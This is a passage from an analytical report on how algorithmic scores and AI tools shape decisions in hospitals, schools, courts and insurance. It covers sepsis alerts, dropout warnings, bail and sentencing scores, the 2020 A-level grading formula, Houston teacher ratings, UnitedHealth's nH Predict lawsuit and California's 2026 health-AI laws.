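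This undermined the forecast that had justified the tool, because the forecast assumed that judges would sentence by risk, but it doesn't show that the judges were wrong. A study that scored them only on reoffending would count every lenient sentence for a high-risk teenager as a prediction error, even if the judge knew the risk and thought a long sentence unjust. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors in this way. Angelova and colleagues make a similar point about sentencing, which is one reason they chose to study bail.

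### The Epic sepsis alert

Researchers can use hospital records to find sepsis cases that a tool missed, because patients with sepsis usually become visibly ill whether or not the software raised an alert. But doctors act on their suspicions before the diagnosis is certain, and the tool bases its prediction partly on the record of those actions.

Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model that Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, included in its software. The model repeatedly calculated a risk score for each patient. Epic had reported good accuracy, but few outsiders had checked it before Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays and counted a score of six or more as an alert,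 a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had a sensitivity of 33 percent, meaning it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It would also have raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients. Only 12 percent of those it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

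Doctors were already treating many of the sepsis cases the model did find. Of those 843 patients, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. That is about one useful warning for every 38 patients flagged, so a nurse who began to doubt the alerts would have had good reason. Changing the alert threshold would not have made the model good at ranking patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63 percent of the time, compared with the 76 to 83 percent that Epic had reported. The study measured the score's accuracy, not its effect on patients.

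A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), suggests where some of Epic's reported accuracy came from. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined the records of about 77,000 patients. When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time. The figure fell to 62 percent when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures because they already suspect an infection, so the model was more accurate once they had less need of its warning.

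Epic revised the model in 2022. That October, the journalist Casey Ross reported in STAT that the company had stopped using antibiotic orders as an input, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 33 percent figure comes from the old version at one hospital, so it is not a sound basis for judging the current one.

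Other systems have better evidence. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, an alert system from Johns Hopkins University, at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between patients. Clinicians may respond faster to typical cases or on quieter days, which could explain some of the gap. Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported that the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego, introduced a system called COMPOSER. They compared periods before and after its introduction, so other changes in care could have contributed. In April 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines blood tests with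 other data from the patient's record.

Staff still have to respond to alerts even when prediction improves. In Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise discusses sepsis alerts alongside the extra work a new tool can add to a shift. A hospital that counts only the cases an alert catches will overlook this extra work.

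### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Since 2012, Wisconsin has used a system that predicts whether pupils will finish high school on time. It uses data such as test scores, attendance and disciplinary records to place each pupil in a risk category, so that schools can help those most likely to drop out while they still have years of school left.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues used nearly a decade of this data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The system accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between two risk categories. A pupil barely inside the high-risk group is much like one barely outside it, except that the school sees a more serious warning for the first. If warnings lead to effective help, that pupil should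 be more likely to graduate.

The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. The comparison covers only pupils near the risk cutoff. Help might work better for pupils at very high risk, or their teachers might already know they are in trouble, in which case a warning might add little.

An accurate ranking can also include many false alarms. The Markup, a news site, reported in *False Alarm* (2023) that almost three-quarters of the pupils who the system predicted would not graduate on time did graduate on time. About nine in ten pupils in Wisconsin graduate, so even pupils at well above average risk will usually finish. Black and Hispanic pupils received false alarms more often than white pupils. This matters if teachers lower their expectations of a pupil with a red label, though comparing graduation rates would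 not show exactly how teachers reacted.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state may not need predictions for individual pupils, because those who drop out are concentrated in particular schools and districts. Suppose that 40 of 100 pupils at one school will drop out, and five of 100 at another. If the state can pay for extra help for 100 pupils, helping everyone at the first school reaches 40 of the 45 who need it. Perfect predictions would reach only five more. If the state can pay for only 45, perfect predictions would reach all 45 who need help, while choosing at random within the first school would reach about 18. The case for choosing schools instead of individual pupils is therefore strongest when the state can afford to help whole schools, or when the problem lies in the school itself, as with a shortage of teachers.

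The main question for a teacher is what to do after a warning. The Wisconsin system can identify a pupil who is likely to drop out, but it cannot identify whether that pupil needs tutoring, a bus pass or treatment for depression.

### How court staff shape the scores

Case records show a bail score and what the judge did with it, but not people's part in producing the score. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people about how the scores are made. Of these, 26 were supervisors and data analysts across 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia. Most of them were pretrial officers, who calculate the scores and write reports for judges, and the group also included 16 public defenders and one judge. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions to watch officers at work and attend bail hearings.

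Virginia's pretrial tool requires an interview with the defendant in jail, and a defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score. Some pretrial officers suspected that jail staff found interviews a nuisance to arrange and so reported refusals that had never happened. One public defender complained that courts treated a missing score as a sign that the client had been uncooperative.

Even when an interview takes place, the officer has to interpret the answers. The tool counts defendants as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a child or adult. One officer thought the question was meant to show whether a person's time had some structure, so he counted work whether or not it was on the books. A stricter colleague could give the same person a worse score.

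Tools without interviews have this problem too. The Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, uses data on earlier violent convictions, but somebody has to decide which offences in the local criminal code count as violent. A manager in one state told Riley that its counties entered data in whatever way made the most sense to them.

Virginia's officers may also override the tool's recommendation openly, with a written reason for the court. Riley uses "override" more broadly, to include adjustments to the inputs that leave no record. Officers made these adjustments for moral, political or professional reasons. An officer who thinks a score is unfair can sometimes change it before a judge sees it.

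In studies based on records, a judge who accepts a score that an officer has adjusted appears to have followed the algorithm, although the officer made part of the decision. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, officers formally recommended departing from the tool in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always towards detention. That figure would not include informal adjustments of the kind Riley describes, which could go in either direction.

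Riley's interviews show what kinds of adjustment occur but not how often. For the first group, Riley approached winners of a grant programme that aims to reduce jail populations, then people other interviewees suggested. In Virginia, Riley contacted all 35 pretrial agencies and spoke to staff from 22. Officers who agree to talk to a researcher may be unusually critical of the tool, while those who bend its rules most may prefer not to discuss it.

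### What federal judges say about AI

Judges have started to use LLMs of their own accord, so court systems may have no central record of how they use them. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed American federal judges in December 2025. They wrote to a random sample of 502 out of 1,738 judges and received 112 replies.

| Most frequent use of any listed AI tool at work | Share of judges who replied |
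|---|---|
| Daily | 5.4% |
| Weekly | 17.0% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5 percent. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) adds that only two judges, 1.8 percent of the small number who replied, said they used AI to draft documents such as orders and opinions. The same number said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5 percent said they used it to "inform decisions".

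The boundary between research and decision is less clear than those categories suggest. A judge who asks an AI tool which precedents matter has let it influence the decision, even if she chooses the outcome and writes the opinion herself. In Pakistan, where researchers could read the chat records, some judges asked JudgeGPT to do part of the judging. The American survey relied instead on judges' own descriptions, and few judges would readily tell a researcher that software had decided a case.

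Some answers also depended on how the question was worded. When given a list of named tools, including the AI features of the legal database Westlaw, 38.4 percent of judges said they had never used any of them at work. When asked what they used AI for, 50.9 percent said they did not use it. Some judges who had tried a tool once or twice may have said they did not use AI, and others may not think of a Westlaw search as AI.

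Judges also differed over whether to let their staff use AI. A third permitted it in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited did not exist. The clerk noticed because she had already done the research, which a clerk who started with the AI would not have done.

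Jaitley and colleagues chose their sample at random, but replying was voluntary. The usual margin of error, about nine points either way, accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used AI, the share of users in the whole sample would be 14 percent instead of 62, and if all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may well have replied more often. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to support conclusions about appeal courts. The survey is also a year old, and both the tools and judges' habits may have changed since.

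### Nurses who cannot change the score

A professional may have the right to disagree with a tool but no practical way to do so. *AI Comes for Nursing*, an AI Now Institute report (Wells and Park, 2026), opens with a nurse called Susan who encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one 12-hour shift. She had asked for the night off but is working because she could find nobody with the power to override the scheduling software. An alert from a remote nurse interrupts her while she is with a patient. Later she checks AI summaries of patients' charts for errors.

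Wells and Park based Susan, a fictional nurse, on the experiences of real nurses. They compiled their list of tools from focus groups, a workshop, and industry and news sources. A composite can make a typical day look worse than it is by combining problems that happened to different nurses in different hospitals into one shift. Focus groups can also attract people with complaints.

A report by the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry, argues that AI is reorganising nursing at significant risk to nurses and patients. It presents the nurses' side of a dispute with employers and software companies. The tools used by Susan, a nurse in the report, schedule her work, interrupt her and give her more to check. The radiotherapy staff whom Baeza and colleagues interviewed were much happier, but they had remained in charge when using their software.

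That difference gives the report some value despite its slant. Most studies in this field examine one tool and one decision, such as whether to treat a patient for sepsis. They would miss a problem caused by one nurse having to deal with eight tools at once. They would also overlook a scheduling system as a threat to clinical judgement, although a nurse with too many patients has less time to question an alert.

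An earlier survey by the union National Nurses United asked more directly whether nurses could override automated scores. Among nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40 percent said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). The union opposes much of hospitals' use of AI, and its survey was not a random sample of American nurses, so the true figure could be much lower. Some nurses may also have been able to get a score changed by asking a doctor or manager. But the question was about what they could do in the software, which leaves less room for opinion than the survey's question about trust, in which 60 percent said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

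## Public disputes over exam grades, teacher dismissals, sentences and insurance cover

Nurses who cannot change a patient's score can do little except complain to a manager. Pupils, teachers, a convicted man and elderly patients have protested in the streets or gone to court over similar complaints. In four of these disputes, officials and companies had to explain publicly how their formulas worked or how they used them.

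Disputes are a poor guide to how often tools go wrong. People don't sue over correct scores, so a tool that serves 99 percent of people well may be known only for how it treated the other 1 percent. Other failures stay hidden because people cannot object to a tool they have not heard of. But disputes that reach court can produce evidence, since a judge can order an organisation to hand over records that no researcher could obtain.

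### England's A-level grades in 2020

English pupils take A-levels at about 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, explains in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that each pupil was to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved.

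Teachers gave every pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the grades to be too generous, and more so at some schools than others. It therefore standardised them, with the aim of making grades comparable between schools, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades* (2020). The method, which Ofqual called the direct centre-level performance approach, had four main steps:

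1. Take the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Adjust them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking, starting at the top.
4. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall results close to those of earlier years.

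In large classes, the formula used teachers' rankings of their students but not the grades the teachers had given them.

Suppose that 60 pupils at a historically weak school took chemistry in the previous three years, and 20 are taking it now.

| Grade | Earlier pupils | Share | Grades available this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A | 3 | 5% | 1 |
| B | 12 | 20% | 4 |
| C | 24 | 40% | 8 |
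| D | 15 | 25% | 5 |
| E | 6 | 10% | 2 |

The teachers give their best pupil an A*, but she gets an A because nobody at the school has had an A* in three years. The second-best pupil, whom the teachers gave an A, gets a B.

The adjustment for GCSE results gives the best pupil only limited help. However good her results, she adds less than one A* to the class's allowance, because no set of GCSEs makes an A* certain. If half of all pupils with GCSE results like hers get an A*, compared with 1 percent of pupils with results like her classmates', she adds 0.5 − 0.01, or 0.49 of an A*. Whether she gets the grade depends on rounding, the national adjustment and the rest of the class.

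Past results predict grades even less reliably in a small class. If each of four pupils has a 20 percent chance of an A, there is a 41 percent chance that none gets one, a 41 percent chance that one does, and an 18 percent chance that two or more do. No fixed number of As fits all three outcomes. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer, and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15.

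This was statistically sensible, but it favoured private schools, which have more small classes and so kept more of their teachers' generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2.0 points at comprehensives.

Results came out on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39 percent of teachers' grades in England, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2 percent. Pupils who had lost university places protested outside the education department. Many objected that their grades had been lowered because of the results of strangers who had attended the same school. Pupils could not appeal themselves, but their school could appeal for them, mainly on the ground that the wrong data had been used. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours.

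The government changed its policy on 17 August and decided to award teachers' grades, according to Ofqual's *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that pupils kept the formula's grade if it was higher.

Across England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the share of grades at A or A* rose from 25 percent in 2019 to 39 percent in 2020 and 45 percent in 2021, when teachers again set the grades, this time without a formula. Pupils cannot have improved that much in two years, so Ofqual had been right that teachers would be generous. But that does not mean the formula graded individual pupils more accurately. Nobody can compare the two methods pupil by pupil, because the exams they would be checked against never took place. Ofqual had tried its method on 2019 data, but teachers had not ranked pupils that year, so it used the order of their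 actual exam marks, which made the test too easy.

Exams returned in 2022, and by 2023 the share of top grades had fallen to 27 percent. Under official guidance, schools should now keep evidence of pupils' work in case exams are cancelled again.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

The Houston school district in Texas used pupils' test results to rate their teachers. It bought *value-added* scores from the software company SAS Institute, whose system is called EVAAS. A value-added formula predicts each pupil's test score, mainly from earlier scores. It then counts any gap between the class's results and the predictions for or against the teacher.

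Chance alone can put a class's average score below its predicted average. A class of 25 pupils might be predicted to average 70 but actually average 67. If pupils' scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 points for reasons unrelated to the teacher, the class average will typically differ by 10 / √25, or 2 points. An average teacher's class would then score three or more points below the prediction about 7 percent of the time. In a district with 1,000 average teachers, this would happen to around 70 of them in any one year.

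Principals traditionally judged teachers by watching them teach. Houston's school district kept these observations but changed its policies so that teachers could lose their jobs over low value-added scores. Soon after introducing the system in 2012, the district announced a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Courthouse News. Daniel Santos, who had won awards for his teaching, was among those rated ineffective.

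The teachers' union and several teachers sued. According to the National Education Policy Center, their complaints included inaccurate scores, tests that did not match the curriculum, and a failure to allow for influences such as parents. Teachers of pupils who were still learning English, or who already had high marks and so had little room to improve, said they were at particular risk of low scores (Education Week, 2017).

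The strongest complaint was about secrecy, because SAS treated its calculations as trade secrets. According to the legal research site Midpage, the district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. Under the US Constitution, a public employer must give an employee *due process*, including a fair chance to contest the reasons, before it takes away a job in which the employee has a protected interest.

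In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith let the due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and that a teacher had no way to find out whether it was. Teachers' scores also depended on one another, so the school district could not correct one without rerunning the analysis for everybody.

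Smith rejected the separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use at all. The Constitution requires only a rational connection between such a policy and a legitimate aim, and a crude measure of good teaching can meet that standard. He also did not think SAS would have to reveal its secrets. If the secrecy made fair dismissals impossible, the district would have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers.

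The district settled the case before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify the scores. The American Federation of Teachers said that this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Texas took control of the district in 2023, and the managers it appointed have again tied teachers' evaluations partly to pupils' test results.

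### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. He scored high on all three of its risk scales.

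The report carried a warning that COMPAS scores should not be used to decide whether an offender went to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores among the reasons for refusing probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company kept its weights secret, that the scores described groups of offenders although he had a right to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

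In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of Loomis's arguments. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records behind his scores, though he could not see how the company weighed them. It accepted the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, so ignoring it would make the scores less accurate. It also found that the scores had not decided the sentence, because the trial judge had other reasons for it, such as Loomis's criminal record.

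They did set limits. A judge may use COMPAS to help decide whether an offender can be supervised safely outside prison, but not to set the length of a sentence, and must give independent reasons for the decision. Any report that includes the scores must warn judges that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
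- nobody had yet completed a study validating the tool for Wisconsin;
- the developers did not design it for sentencing.

The third warning followed a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS that the judges cited, as ProPublica noted in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). Equivant, which makes the tool, presented the ruling as an endorsement in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*.

The weak point in this reasoning is that judges have no reason to read a score unless it sometimes changes a sentence. It matters most in borderline cases, where defendants can receive a different sentence because of a calculation that neither they nor the judge can examine. Checking the inputs would reveal a wrongly recorded conviction, but it would not show whether the formula gives a factor too much or too little weight.

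The warnings probably do little to help. In 2021 Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested them on 878 Americans with jury experience, who read about 50 real defendants and saw the tool's predictions. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail, and did not help them identify who would reoffend. When the researchers added striking graphics, feedback and payment for correct answers, people followed the tool less, but mostly in cases where it was closer to the truth.

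The participants were not judges and decided on bail, not sentences, so the experiment does not settle how judges behave. But the warnings are the same in every case, so any reader learns only that a score may be wrong, not whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. Loomis's judge had a caution in front of him and still cited the scores.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left Wisconsin's rules in place.

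### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Potter (2026), a long-standing critic of the insurance industry, recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Lokken's family paid for almost a year of further care until he died. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a case filed in November 2023 against UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth.

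The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They allege that the company cut off care based on nH Predict, a naviHealth tool, against their doctors' advice. The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate the length of their stay in a nursing facility. According to Potter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

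UnitedHealth Group denies this. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers describe nH Predict as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or equipment before a patient leaves. They say that about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar staff) may approve care but not refuse it. The coordinators refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors employed as medical directors, who, according to the memorandum, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the tool.

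Both accounts could be partly true. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of a patient's need for care, although it says the final schedule rests on their clinical judgement. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target might refer patients to a medical director as soon as the predicted stay ended. The tool would then influence which patients faced a possible refusal even if no doctor looked at its estimate.

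The evidence does not support the 90 percent error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90 percent of refusals were overturned when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients did. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which would not show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because they send in new documents. This is another form of the selective labels problem, since nobody examines the refusals that patients accept.

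The allegation is still serious because, if hardly anyone appeals and most appeals succeed, an insurer can save money on refusals that would be overturned on review. Industry-wide figures show a similar pattern. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, that patients appealed about 12 percent of refusals, and that more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, which means roughly one refusal in ten was overturned.

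US Senate investigators found in October 2024 that the rate at which UnitedHealthcare refused to cover care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the nH Predict tool. The company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with the tool, so the finding does not show how much of the increase nH Predict caused.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two based on the insurance contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. These claims concern who made the decisions, not whether Lokken needed more care. Tunheim also let the patients sue without first exhausting Medicare's appeals process (DLA Piper, 2025).

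In March 2026, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over internal documents (*Order*, 2026), including records of how it developed nH Predict, what incentives care coordinators had, and how an internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company may withhold the source code, data and rules, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the claim that the company broke a promise about who makes decisions.

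In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients now argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review by clinicians that it promised. On 1 September the company won permission to add a new defence, that courts cannot second-guess prices filed with a regulator, according to a minute entry from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and had set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial, but the September hearing reopened some of those dates. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose their cover.

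Humana, another insurer, faces a similar case over the same tool. In a separate case, patients allege that Cigna's doctors used software to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, a doctor approved each refusal without using professional judgement.

### How the objections fared

| Objection | A-levels | Houston | Loomis | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Widespread complaint | Judge rejected it as a ground of its own | Judges required a warning | Does not decide the remaining claims |
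| Secrecy | Ofqual published its method | Judge let the claim go to trial | Judges required a warning | Company may withhold the source code |
| Group average | Main complaint | Score did not allow for home life | Judges required a warning | Patients say it overrode their own doctors |
| Lack of appeal | Only schools could appeal | Teachers could not check a score | Loomis could appeal his sentence | Patients rarely appeal |

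Much of the anger was about inaccuracy, but claims of inaccuracy had little success in court. Proving that a tool is inaccurate requires a correct answer to compare its results with, and there was none for A-level grades or good teaching. In Houston, the legal standard allowed a crude measure anyway. The claims that survived in Houston and Minnesota were about procedure, which a judge can assess without knowing how accurate the tool is.

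The secrecy of the tools helped the teachers' case but not Loomis's, mainly because the tools had different roles. A low EVAAS score could itself be the reason for a dismissal, while COMPAS was officially one consideration among several. An employer or a court can therefore defend a secret tool by calling it advisory, so it is important to find out how much weight people give it in practice. Publishing a method doesn't guarantee that people will accept it either. Ofqual published more than 300 pages about its method on results day, which helped critics explain its flaws.

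The speed of each outcome had little to do with the strength of the argument. The government backed down four days after A-level pupils all got their results on the same morning. Insurers refuse cover to one patient at a time, often when the patient is ill, and the patients' case has lasted three years.

### Treating a person by the group average

All four formulas judged an individual partly by what had happened to other people. Grove and Meehl's defence of statistical prediction applies here too. Experts also rely on similar past cases, and forecasts that ignored those cases would be less accurate.

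That is a good defence of a forecast, but several of these decisions had a different purpose. An A-level grade shows universities what a pupil has learned. A pupil who has mastered chemistry deserves an A* even if nobody at her school has earned one before, and her coursework is better evidence of what she knows than earlier pupils' results. A sentence is partly a punishment for what the offender did, which is why the Wisconsin judges would not let a risk score set its length. One condition for Medicare to pay for a nursing facility is that the patient needs skilled care every day. The average stay of similar patients helps a nurse plan, but it does not show whether this patient still needs that care.

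If half of similar patients leave by day 17, an insurer that stopped paying then would stop too early for the other half. The target of 1 percent is about four hours of a 17-day stay, much more precision than anyone could achieve for a single patient. It makes more sense as an average over many patients, but then a coordinator who allowed one patient a long stay would have a reason to shorten someone else's.

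Developers can partly meet the objection by adding facts about the individual, so that the formula compares each person with a smaller, more similar group. But a smaller group provides fewer past cases to learn from. Ofqual had too few cases for classes of five and had to rely on the teachers.

The objection is strongest when individuals can do nothing to change the result. Loomis was assessed partly on his own criminal record, but the best pupil in a weak school could not sit an exam, influence the earlier pupils' grades that affected hers, or appeal. Letting her submit her own work to an examiner would have answered much of her complaint, even if the formula had set her provisional grade.

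## Laws on who decides and who is liable

The courts in Houston, Wisconsin and Minnesota had to apply constitutional and contract law that was not written for decision tools. Legislators in California and the European Union have passed rules specifically about these tools. Most of these rules keep a professional involved in the decision, but few protect a professional who disagrees with the tool. Negligence law determines who pays when a decision harms someone, and it can give doctors reasons largely unrelated to the patient for following or overriding a tool.

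### California's duty to preserve judgement

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, a bill that the California Nurses Association had sponsored, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices and has two main rules:

- They must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician can still exercise independent professional judgement when an AI tool informs a patient's care.
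- They may not use AI to carry out independently any clinical task that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing one.

The California bill should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most of the state's bills signed this year. It covers AI systems that make predictions or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, such as a machine-learned sepsis alert. It does not cover a points score that a nurse adds up on paper, even if hospital rules give that score as much power.

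AB 1979 does not define "reasonable steps". Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in Sacramento, needed a doctor's approval to depart from the protocol after a sepsis alert. Under the law, her hospital could argue that she kept her independent judgement because she was free to ask a doctor. She could reply that her judgement was not independent if she needed someone else's permission to act on it. The duty to take reasonable steps covers only decisions within a clinician's scope of practice, and withholding a treatment that a protocol requires may fall outside a nurse's scope.

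Enforcement falls mostly to the licensing boards. The state's medical boards can act against doctors who break the rules, and a board can seek a court order if the use of AI amounts to practising without a licence. AB 1979 does not set up a complaints procedure for a nurse whose hospital ignores its duty.

Newsom signed SB 503 on the same day. It requires developers of health AI and the organisations that use it to identify, document and reduce specified risks of bias. Those organisations must also keep monitoring for these risks.

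An earlier California law on insurers, SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) reports that software may help process requests for care, but only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may decide whether the care is medically necessary. The software must also consider the patient's medical history and may not rely solely on data about a group. This requirement addresses one of the main complaints about nH Predict, but SB 1120 covers state-regulated plans, and federal law governs the Medicare Advantage plans in the UnitedHealth case.

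### Two bills that the governor vetoed

The final text of AB 2575, given in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have made two changes to the law on what happens after a clinician disagrees with a tool.

The proposal would have prohibited employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding or relying on a clinical AI tool. Workers would still have had to meet professional standards and follow their employer's written policies, except any that required them to accept the tool's output. A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

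AB 2575 would also have prevented a company that made a faulty tool, or a hospital that chose it, from escaping liability by arguing that a nurse or doctor's failure to override the tool was a *superseding cause*. This is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's mistake and the harm. The company or hospital could still have argued that the clinician shared the blame.

The California Hospital Association and its allies, including physician groups, objected that health workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review, and that this could harm patients. The objection overstates what the final text allowed, because health workers still had to meet the standard of care.

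According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom gave a narrower reason for his veto, objecting that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. The bill tried to avoid this by stating that the commissioner need not make a final ruling on whether a worker had met those standards. But if a hospital claimed that it had dismissed a nurse for endangering a patient, not for overriding an alert, the commissioner could hardly test that claim without forming a view of the nurse's decision. Newsom's objection therefore has some force, although a panel of clinicians could have advised the commissioner. His veto message did not discuss the superseding-cause rule.

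SB 903, a mental health bill, would have let professionals use AI only for limited support and barred AI from making therapeutic decisions, talking to clients on its own, detecting their emotions, or producing treatment plans without a professional's review, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk*. The Senate passed the bill 40 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 74 to 1, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows.

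Newsom considered these restrictions too broad, giving the example of a requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results. Under the bill, software could have added up the answers to a depression questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the total. That could cause delays in a state where nearly a third of residents live in areas short of mental health staff. Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* gives that figure in support of the bill. Newsom invited legislators to try again with a narrower version. In the meantime, AB 1979 will stop a clinic from letting AI do a therapist's licensed work, but its two main rules do not bind a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public.

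*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had campaigned for. Both bills they lost were about health care.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

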